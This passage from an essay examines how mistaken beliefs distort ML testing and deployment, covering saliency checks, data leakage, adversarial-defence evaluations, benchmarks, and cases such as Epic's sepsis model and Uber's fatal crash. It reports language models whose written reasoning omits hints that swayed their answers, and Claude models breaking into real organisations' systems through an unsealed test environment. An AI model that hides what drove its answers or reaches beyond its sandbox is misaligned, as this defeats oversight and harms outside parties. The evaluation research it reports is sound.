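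The team also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, and these networks memorised their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model, produced similar pictures. A neat outline of a bird can therefore appear even when the network has learned nothing about birds, though an engineer who sees it will naturally think that the network used the bird to reach its answer.

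Passing this test shows only that a map depends on the network, which is a weak requirement. Developers of newer methods still use the test. *SUNY* (2023) reports that its method passes and illustrates the result with one example image.

#### Shortcuts nobody suspected

A harder test is whether explanations reveal a shortcut that the engineer hasn't thought of. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests this with networks trained to rely on a planted clue: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers counted a network as relying on the clue only if adding it to other images switched the network's answer more than 85% of the time. They also trained normal networks that ignored the clues.

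If the engineer already suspects the tag and examines an image that contains one, the maps do mark it. They also tend to mark it when the network ignores it. The team compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical and unrelated photographs score almost 0. These are the results for the plain gradient, which had passed the 2018 test:

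| Task | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating bone age | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Grading knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Naming dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 |

For the dogs, the map matched the ideal more closely when the network was not using the tag. An engineer who saw the map could easily have rejected a sound model.

If the engineer looks only at images without a tag, no map can highlight the tag. The maps from a network with a shortcut differed somewhat from a normal network's, but an engineer usually has only one network and nothing to compare it with. None of the methods reliably exposed the background blur, even when the researchers were looking for it.

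Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), people who saw only predictions gave a model with a shortcut a median rating of 4. Those who also saw explanations gave it a median of 3, whichever of three types they saw. When the researchers told people in advance about possible shortcuts, only the group using TCAV clearly rejected the model, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user names, such as "striped pattern".

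The paper concludes that the tools were ineffective for unknown shortcuts, but its median ratings are slightly more favorable. Without a warning, people who used TCAV or saliency maps gave normal models a median rating of 4 and models with shortcuts a 3. The explanations did make them hesitate about the right models, but hesitation won't stop a release if nobody can say what is wrong. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different measure and argued that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts.

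### What do practitioners do when explanations disagree?

Two tools can explain the same answer differently without either being faulty. Suppose a model's score is 3a + b, and an applicant has a = 1 and b = 5. The plain gradient measures how fast the score changes with each feature. It gives 3 for a and 1 for b, so a matters more by this measure. Another common method multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, which in this example measures how much each feature adds to the score. It gives 3 for a and 5 for b, so b matters more.

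Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found this pattern in neural networks when they compared six explanation methods on data about criminal defendants and loan applicants. The plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradient-times-value agreed well with Integrated Gradients, but the methods in one pair disagreed strongly with those in the other. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the most important words.

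Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree. In a separate study, the team showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the time, people chose a method for its theory or because its paper was more recent. Nearly as often, they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. Someone who chooses this way discards any explanation that contradicts their beliefs, so explanation tools can't correct those beliefs.

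The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of practitioners resolve disagreements between explanations by arbitrary rules of thumb or don't know how to resolve them. It comes from only 14 people, those who said they encountered such disagreements at work and described what they did. Seven had a personal rule, such as using a favourite method, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring which explanation fits the model better. With so few respondents, the true share could be from about 60% to 96%.

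*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) responded by training models so that explanation methods agree more often, and deliberately took no position on whether the explanations are right. Greater agreement spares engineers some frustration but could also remove a useful warning, since disagreement at least shows that a single tool's output is incomplete.

#### How do people check an explanation?

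Recent evidence comes from Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. Forty-three researchers and practitioners answered their survey, about two thirds of them academics. Nine had used only directly readable models, so the main results cover the other 34, who could choose several answers:

| How they checked that explanations were correct | Number of 34 |
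|---|---|
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 15 |
| Made simple checks suited to the subject | 13 |
| Used a quantitative measure | 12 |
| Ran a user study | 4 |
| Didn't check, but the explanations fitted their expectations | 5 |
| Didn't check, and weren't sure | 3 |

People most often check explanations by comparing them with expert knowledge, but this can favor inaccurate explanations. If a network diagnoses pneumonia from the lettering on an X-ray, a radiologist will reject an accurate explanation that highlights the lettering and accept an inaccurate one that highlights the lungs. Experts can judge whether a model's reasons are good only after another test has established what those reasons are.

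Fifteen of the 34 said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Eighteen had picked their method because it was easy to use or well documented, and only 10 because rigorous research supported it. Still, 26 said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. They may be right, but people who found the tools useless were probably less likely to answer, and Kaur's participants were also satisfied with charts they had misread. Twenty of the 34 had used explanations to increase trust in a model, which makes sense only if they already knew the model deserved that trust.

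### Does written reasoning explain a language model's answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers test whether this text accurately records how a model reached its answer by asking the model the same multiple-choice question twice. The second time, they add a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint almost certainly had an effect, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

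A model's written reasoning often leaves out such hints. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites 2025 measurements by Chen and colleagues in which the hints appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning about a quarter of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's about 40% of the time. Young tested 12 models with publicly available parameters and found rates from about 40% to 90%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was about 75% in this test, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. The overall average was about 70% or 80%, depending on which automated judge read the reasoning. A figure from one model or test therefore may not hold for another.

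A rougher keyword count suggested that the final answers mentioned the hints much less often than the reasoning did. Someone who sees only a model's answer and its justification will learn even less about what determined the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can be incomplete without being false, since any short text has to leave out most of what happened inside the network. They took reasoning that failed the hint test and ran other tests on it, such as replacing it with "..." to see whether the answer changed. In some of the models, more than half of the failures passed another test, so the text had helped produce the answer. When they sampled many responses to the same question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to about 90% for one model. For hints hidden in formatting, extra samples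 made little difference.

They don't claim that all written reasoning is faithful, and their distinction is fair, but it doesn't help much with shortcuts. An engineer who wants to know whether a model relies on something improper needs the detail that incomplete reasoning leaves out. A mention of the professor is good evidence that the hint mattered, but its absence is only weak evidence that the hint had no effect.

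### When does a tool correct a belief?

Explanation tools have exposed real shortcuts that image classifiers had learned. Adebayo and colleagues cite an early example, a classifier that identified wolves by the snow behind them. Saliency methods also led researchers to the source tags on horse pictures, a finding they then checked by removing a tag.

A calculation shows why the extra step matters. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model relies on a hospital tag. Suppose also that the saliency map marks the tag for 90% of models that rely on it and for 60% of those that don't. If the map marks the tag, the chance rises only to

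(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%

Now the engineer erases the tag instead. If that changes the answer for 95% of models that rely on the tag and 5% of those that don't, a changed answer raises the chance from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 83%

The rates are invented, but the principle holds for any tool. An explanation is evidence for a belief only to the extent that it would have looked different if the belief were false. A map that looks the same for a trained network and a random one, or an explanation that the engineer chose because it seemed right, can raise confidence in a belief but can't correct it. The map can still help engineers decide what to erase, and few people would have thought of the tag without it.

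Directly readable models avoid part of the problem, because a GAM's curves describe the GAM exactly. In Kaur's study, the GAM was as accurate as the complex model (90.7% against 90.4%), and people read its charts better than SHAP's. They were also more suspicious of the model when the charts were false. But Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) point out in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* that a readable model can grow too large to read. They also cite experiments in which seeing a model's workings made people worse at correcting its mistakes. Nobody knows how to build a readable equivalent of a large language model.

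Readability also does not make people act on what they see. The participant who decided that the spike at age 38 "makes sense" was looking at a GAM, whose curve describes the model exactly. Druce's team made the opposite mistake, blaming the explanation software for a fault in their game-playing agent.

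## How do mistaken beliefs shape the choice of tests?

No team can test a system on every kind of input, so engineers mostly test where they expect trouble. An engineer who thinks a model handles rare cases well will test other things. The rare cases then go untested, and after a few months without seeing a failure, the engineer is even more confident that the model handles them well.

Running a test doesn't always break this loop, because the engineer also chooses the test and may be wrong about what it can reveal.

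### How much is a pass worth?

Suppose an engineer is 80% sure that a system is robust, and a robust system passes a certain test 99% of the time. The value of a pass then depends on how often a flawed system would fail. If it would fail 90% of the time, it would pass 10% of the time, and a pass justifies a confidence of

(0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.10) ≈ 97.5%

If a flawed system would fail only 10% of the time, a pass justifies

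(0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.90) ≈ 81.5%

The engineer sees the same result in both cases. Someone who mistakes the second test for the first will put the chance that the system is flawed at one in 40, when it is nearly one in five. This error comes from the wrong belief about the test, even if the starting estimate of 80% was reasonable.

An engineer who thinks a test is equally likely to be weak or strong should be about 89% confident after a pass. It would take about 24 passes on weak tests to justify the same confidence as one pass on the strong test, and only if each weak test had its own chance of exposing the flaw. Running one weak test 24 times may add nothing, because it can miss the same flaw every time. A failure, even on the weak test, should cut the engineer's confidence from 80% to about 29%.

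A pass also applies only to the model that was tested, since retraining with the same method can produce a model that behaves differently.

### Nine defences against adversarial examples

Research on defences against adversarial examples offers the best record of people misjudging their own tests, because other researchers retested the same defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences for image classifiers from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. The papers argued that the defences would withstand an attacker who knew the network in full. Seven of the nine seemed strong because they blocked the search for adversarial examples that their makers had used to test them. Under a better test, six of those seven failed completely and one failed partly.

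The usual test is a search that works like climbing a hill in fog, where the climber can't see the top but can feel which way the ground slopes. At each step, the search uses the slope, or gradient, of the network's error to change the pixels in ways that increase the error. If the error gets high enough, the search has found an adversarial example.

The seven defences disrupted the gradient, the slope that a search for adversarial examples follows, but did not remove the examples. Some made the slope a series of flat steps, which left no gradient to follow. Others added randomness, so the gradient pointed in a different direction each time. In the rest, a long chain of calculations made the gradient too small or too large to use. The search got stuck, and the researchers concluded that there were no adversarial examples to find. Athalye's team found them by searching in ways that got around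 these obstacles.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under the better test |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing images before classifying them | over 60% | 0% |
| Resizing and padding images at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moving images towards more typical ones (PixelDefend) | 46% | 9% |
| Coding pixel values in steps, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

(The rows use different image collections and different limits on the size of a change, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.)

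#### Reasons for not testing harder

Some of the teams explained in print why they did not run a stronger test. The random resizing team considered an attack that would account for many more of the random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible" and added that it might not work anyway. Athalye's team then carried out an attack of this kind, and the defence's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. The PixelDefend team also ruled out an attack on their whole system because they thought the calculation would be too difficult and take too much computing power.

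Another team tested a network that switched off some of its units at random, but let the search for inputs that would fool it take only one step. Goodfellow and colleagues had shown that one step can be enough to fool an ordinary network, but it is a poor test of a network that responds differently every time. Under a more thorough search, this network's accuracy also fell to zero.

A fourth group did try to defeat its own method, which was meant to detect adversarial examples rather than resist them. The group tried a clever attack, and when it failed, they took this as evidence that the method was hard to evade. Athalye's team found that a simpler attack worked. The detector missed adversarial examples that fooled the original network by a wide margin, even when the attacker didn't know the detector was there.

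The step-coding defence shows how a belief about the cause of a problem can lead people to misread a test. Its makers accepted the theory that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear systems, so they coded pixel values to break the linearity. In their own tests, the network kept 80% accuracy when they attacked it with full knowledge of it, but only 67% when they used images prepared on a different network. An attacker can always ignore extra knowledge, so having it should never make an attack weaker. The better explanation was that the full-knowledge attack wasn't working properly.

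The weak attack also made the system less robust. The network was adversarially trained only on weak attacks, and its accuracy against a strong one was 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training without the special coding.

The 47% defence was one of two that held up, both of which used adversarial training. Its developers had run all the checks that Athalye and colleagues recommend. The other team had used a strong attack from the start and reported an accuracy of only 16%, which Athalye's team confirmed to within a point. That result must have looked poor at a conference where others were reporting 60% or 80%.

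The weak tests may also have another cause, which is that a team that wants to publish has good reason to stop testing while its numbers look impressive, whatever it believes. The teams that refused to try "impossible" attacks do seem to have misjudged them, because nobody would knowingly publish a claim that a rival could disprove within months. We can't tell whether the team that took a single step held a false belief or was in a hurry.

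The results also apply only to the conditions that each team set for itself. The method that repairs images, for example, may do better against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it works.

### Did better testing habits help?

Researchers responded with adaptive attacks, which they design for the particular defence they are testing. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then examined 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most left the network no better protected than a comparable one without the defence.

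Almost all of the 13 papers included an adaptive attack. Many researchers had reused one that defeated an earlier defence, without working out how to aim it at the new one. In some cases, the search was optimising the wrong quantity, so even a perfect search could have failed to find an image that fooled the network. The researchers could truthfully report that they had used adaptive attacks, but readers could learn little from that label about whether the attack would have broken a flawed defence.

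Tramèr's team used only well-known tools, and its attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. The team describes the problem as one of method, and suspects that earlier work was partly to blame, because papers that broke a defence usually showed only the final attack and not how it was found. The teams behind 12 of the 13 defences agreed that the new attacks worked, and the other team didn't reply to the first message.

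Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so the 13 are not a random sample, but they fixed the list before they knew the results and reported every result. Counting the earlier nine, 20 of 22 published defences were weaker than their makers had said. Someone starting from this record in 2020 would have given a new defence about a 9% chance of being as good as reported. Even passing the strong test in the example above would have raised this only to about 50%.

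#### A checklist that became a proof

Athalye and colleagues had listed five warning signs that a defence is blocking the search:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attacker who can't see inside the network does better than one who can.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it may change the image.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the search misses.
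- Allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful.

Each of the five signs is an absurd result that should make the tester suspect the test. The list came with a warning that it might not cover every case, but it became common to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers as examples of the trend.

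They tested one of these defences, which adds random noise inside a network during adversarial training and afterwards. Its makers had reported none of the five signs. Popovic's team compared it with the same network trained without noise, on photographs from 100 classes:

| Largest change to any pixel | Without noise | With noise, ordinary test | With noise, test that allows for the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
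| 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

The noise seemed to add about 5 or 10 percentage points on the ordinary test, but it actually subtracted about 3 or 6. The network was still fairly robust because of adversarial training. An engineer who relied on the ordinary test would have kept the noise, even though it was harmful.

One counterexample is enough to show that a defence can pass the checklist and still be unsound. It doesn't show how often the checklist misleads, and the five signs are still useful when they appear. Users mistakenly assumed that because a blocked search often produces these signs, a search without them can't be blocked. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding their better test to the list, but warn that the longer list may miss cases too.

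### When test data are not really new

A held-out test is useful only if the model has had no help with the test data. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) studied what happens when researchers wrongly believe this condition holds, in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. They define data leakage as a misleading link between a model's inputs and the answer, where the link comes from how someone collected, sampled or prepared the data. Because the link won't be there in the situation the researchers want to draw conclusions about, the test score is usually too high.

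Leakage can happen even when a team carefully sets test data aside. Suppose a team has ten tissue images from each of 100 patients and holds back a random fifth of the images. For any test image, the chance that all nine of that patient's other images were also held back is about 0.2⁹, or one in two million. Practically every test image therefore comes from a patient whose other images were used in training. To measure how well the model works on new patients, the team has to hold back every image from some patients. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a real tissue study with this mistake.

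They distinguish eight types of leakage, which fall into three groups:

- The training and test data are not properly separate. Some researchers have no test set at all. Others fill in missing values using both sets together, or leave duplicates in both.
- The model uses information that it shouldn't have. One study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether patients were taking drugs for high blood pressure.
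- The test data don't represent the cases of interest. A study of autism left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

The third group is broad enough to include the pneumonia networks that Zech and colleagues tested at other hospitals. Many engineers would describe the problem with those networks as distribution shift.

#### The four papers on civil war

To see how much leakage matters, Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed research that predicts civil wars from facts such as a country's wealth and type of government. They found 12 papers that had used separate test data and published all their data and code. Four of these claimed that complex machine-learning models were much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage errors in all four and none in the other eight. With the errors corrected, the complex models were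 no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC, the measure of ranking that Zech's team also used, shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

If errors were unrelated to a paper's claims, the chance of four errors falling on exactly those four papers would be 1 in 495. One reason for the match is that complex models exploit leaks more readily than simple ones, so a leak makes them look superior. Another may be that nobody looked for a fault. The authors expected complex models to win, and would probably have checked their code if those models had lost. Their test results matched that expectation, and leading political science journals published them.

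Nine of the 12 papers gave no significance test or margin of error when they compared models. One paper tested its model on data with only 11 outbreaks of civil war and reported an AUC of 0.85, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95.

#### How common is leakage?

Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. A later version of their list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, covered 30 fields and 648 papers by May 2024. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* suggests that the true number is far higher, because researchers have looked systematically in only a few fields.

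These totals don't measure how often leakage happens, because they count only the papers in which somebody found a problem. The reviews behind them give a better idea, though the share of papers with problems varies widely: 156 of 171 in law, 22 of 30 in computer security and 18 of 122 in one review of brain imaging. The computer security figure is surprising because looking for hidden weaknesses is part of the job in that field.

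Many of these authors were specialists in medicine or law who had taken up machine learning as a tool, so the figures may not apply to professional engineers. Engineers can also try a model on a small scale before they rely on it, which soon exposes a badly inflated score. A political scientist who predicts civil wars would have to wait too long for enough new wars to run such a test. Even so, Narayanan, a computer scientist, says he has made such errors several times and expects to make more.

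Kapoor and Narayanan propose a 21-question form on which researchers justify each step. They report that it would have exposed the leaks in all four papers, but acknowledge that a wrong answer could falsely reassure a reviewer. The five warning signs carry much the same risk. A reviewer can check the answers on the form only if the code and data are public.

### What do language-model benchmarks measure?

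Even with clean data, a test can measure something other than what it is named for. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models between 2018 and 2024. They looked for construct validity, meaning that a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

| What the reviewers found | Share |
|---|---|
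| The paper defines what it wants to measure | 78.2% |
| That definition is contested (of papers that give one) | 47.8% |
| The paper offers evidence that the test measures the right thing | 53.4% |
| The paper uses error margins or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| The tasks are complete tasks from real life | under 10% |

Scores reported without error margins can mislead developers. Suppose model A gets 80% of 200 questions right and model B gets 84%. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 200) ≈ 3.8 points. The 4-point gap could easily be luck, but a developer who sees only the two scores will probably choose model B.

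About 12% of the papers took their questions only from sources that were easy to get, and another 27% did so in part. As an example of the danger, Bean and colleagues describe an American mathematics contest that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model could do well on it and still go wrong when the numbers are large. A developer who assumes that the contest measures arithmetic in general has no reason to test large numbers.

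Benchmarks can also make a model look worse than it is. About a fifth of them require answers in a particular format, and a correct answer in the wrong format earns no credit. The developer may then conclude that the model lacks the ability being tested.

The review shows what authors wrote, which is not always what they did or believed. Someone may have checked a benchmark carefully and left the check out of the paper. The reviewers also made many judgment calls, and when two of them coded the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance). The 16% figure is low enough that some disagreement wouldn't change the conclusion, but I would not rely on the exact share of contested definitions.

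Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 56 benchmarks by running 53 models on them. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in a similar order. Safety benchmarks with the same label often produced quite different rankings. Rankings from benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often matched as closely as rankings from benchmarks for the same ability.

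BBQ is a set of questions meant to measure social bias, but its accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. A company deciding whether to release a model with improved reasoning may therefore see a higher BBQ score and believe that the model has become less biased. Desai's team found that this score is often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial model, which leaves no other reported result that could reveal the mistake.

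Weak agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that one of them is bad, because "bias" covers many things and two sound tests could measure different parts of it. No bias test is known to be right, so there is no standard to check the others against. But whether the tests are flawed or just measure different things, a developer who treats the result of one as a measure of bias in general is making a mistake.

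### A test environment that was not sealed

Engineers can also be wrong about the environment a test runs in. In 2026, Anthropic and its partner Irregular were testing how well Claude models could break into computer systems. Both companies believed the test environment had no internet connection, but it did. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, and neither company knew about the connection until July.

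Anthropic started checking for intrusions only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either, so nobody had complained. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered a real system. A spot check of 1,000 random runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Testing the connection before the first run would have been a much stronger check and far less work.

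The first review repeated the mistake on a smaller scale, because it covered only the runs in which staff believed a model could have reached the internet and left out others that had also been connected. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic came across these runs and found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million records of many kinds, including those that staff had no particular reason to suspect, and found no other cases as serious.

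The belief that the environment was sealed also limited what Anthropic tested before release. The company had never given its models a security exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no permitted solution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on the environment's configuration to contain the models. Anthropic now asks testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation.

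Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic. News reports such as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) drew on the company's account, and in September METR had only just agreed to investigate independently. The company had little reason to invent an embarrassing mistake, but it later qualified its July explanation that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had said they believed.

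## How do mistaken beliefs reach deployed systems?

A deployed system may fail because of cost, haste or a risk that its builders knowingly took. A failure should be attributed to a mistaken belief only if records show what the builders believed, which decision rested on that belief, and what happened as a result. The belief is usually the hardest to establish, because engineers rarely write down why they think a system is ready, and after a failure a company may prefer to present a deliberate risk as an honest mistake. The link to a decision matters because a team with a false belief might have released the system even without it.

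If the builders reversed the decision as soon as the truth came out, they probably had not known it earlier. But this is only a hint, because a company caught taking a known risk often reverses its decision too.

Of four well-known failures, only OpenAI's flattering chatbot meets the standard fully, and there the evidence comes from the company itself.

### Spending in place of medical need

Many US health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program, which gave each patient a risk score. Patients with high enough scores qualified for help. The score was meant to identify people with great medical needs, but it predicted how much their care would cost. Spending was the proxy target, the measurable quantity that stood in for need.

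Health care spending depends on whether people can get care as well as on how sick they are. This makes cost a flawed measure of need, though it looks sensible because sick people need more care and insurers record every payment. Suppose two patients have the same five chronic illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and will cost $12,000 next year, while the other struggles to get appointments and will cost $7,000. If help goes to everyone whose predicted cost is above $10,000, even a model that predicts costs perfectly will leave the second patient out.

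In the United States, health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to reach the same score. At the score that automatically qualified people for help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified. According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, removing the disparity would raise their share to 46.5%. In a programme with 1,000 places, that means 465 Black patients instead of 177, so the choice of target excluded about 62% of the Black patients who should have qualified. The researchers calculated the 46.5% figure, rather than measuring it in a trial, by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff.

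An engineer could have checked the program's accuracy separately for Black and White patients and found nothing wrong, because it predicted costs about equally well for both. But cost was also the proxy for illness used in training, so someone had to compare the scores with a separate measure of illness to see the problem.

The decision and its consequences are well documented in this case, but the belief is inferred from the design. A health system that mainly wanted to reduce its spending might have chosen cost on purpose, and cost would have been the right target for that aim. The manufacturer's reaction suggests that the choice was a mistake. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, confirmed the result and worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with health, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84%.

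### A sepsis alarm that came too late

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic, which supplies medical records software to many US hospitals, also offers a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Epic measured how well the model ranked patients by AUC, as Zech's team did for pneumonia, and reported 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals had already installed the model by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

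Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert level the researchers tested, the model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays but caught only 843 of the sepsis cases. For every 1,000 stays, it caught 22 cases, missed 44 and raised 159 false alarms. A hospital could lower the alert level to catch more cases, but this would also produce more false alarms. The AUC would stay the same because it does not depend on the alert level.

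The two figures differ mainly because the two teams meant different things by predicting sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objected that it defined sepsis and its onset by billing codes. A billing code shows that someone diagnosed sepsis and charged for treating it. If doctors missed a case, the patient counts as not having sepsis. If the recorded onset is later than the real one, an alarm that goes off after doctors have started treatment can count as a successful prediction.

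When Wong and colleagues also included scores from the first three hours after onset, the AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.80, which is within Epic's range. By then, doctors have often begun to respond, and a model can use the orders they have entered in the record. The 0.80 may therefore show that the model can tell which patients have sepsis, but a hospital buying an early-warning system needs to know whether it will warn anyone in time, and 0.63 is the better guide to that.

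This case is the weakest of the four and meets the standard only in part. Epic's published figure shows what the company measured, not what its engineers expected the model to do for doctors. The buyers may have held the false belief, since they could easily have read "0.76 to 0.83" as a promise of early warning, but the study did not ask hospitals why they had installed the model. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study, so the company did not concede a mistake either. The evidence of harm is also incomplete, because the researchers counted missed cases and false alarms in one health system's past records but did not show that the model harmed patients.

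### Uber's pedestrian

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a log of what the software did.

The software used each object's type, the usual goal of objects of that type and the object's recent positions to predict its path. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along it. A pedestrian away from a crossing had no assigned goal, because Uber's design did not account for people who cross elsewhere. The software could still have predicted the woman's path from her movement if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. But it never classified her as one, and it discarded her previous positions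 each time it changed its classification.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
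| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time, though people often retell the crash as a car that could not see her. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second. Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by only 5 m/s² each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach. In that time the car would have covered about 25 metres and slowed to 15 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes another 15² / (2 × 7) ≈ 16 metres, for a total of about 41 metres. The car was that far from the pedestrian a little over two seconds before impact, so a correct prediction at any point in the three seconds before that would have let it stop in time.

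The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was designed to wait one second before braking. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this pause because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The pause was supposed to give the software time to check the hazard, or the human operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the pause began. Even after the pause, the design did not allow maximum braking if the car could no longer avoid the collision and braking would only make it less severe.

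Uber was relying on the operator, but she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

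Uber had also switched off the collision warning and automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, more than a second before Uber's software recognised the emergency.

The records don't show that Uber's engineers believed people cross only at crossings. The NTSB calls the risk from the system's limitations "anticipated", since this was a test vehicle and everyone expected it to fail sometimes. Leaving out people who cross elsewhere may have been a gap that the engineers knew about and planned to close later. The belief that the operator would cover such gaps mattered more. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of automation complacency, the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to stop watching it.

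Some evidence suggests carelessness as well as a mistaken belief about how people behave. Uber banned operators from using mobile devices while driving and had a policy of random checks on camera footage, so somebody there had considered that operators might be distracted. But IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the company could not produce records showing whether or when it had checked for phone use. The decision and the death are beyond doubt, so the case fully meets two parts of the standard and partly meets the first.

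The test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Most of those trips probably gave Uber no information about what would happen when someone crossed in an unexpected place while the operator was looking down, though the number of trips could have made anyone confident. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, allowed maximum braking to soften an impact, and made Volvo's safety systems available again.

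### The update that flattered its users

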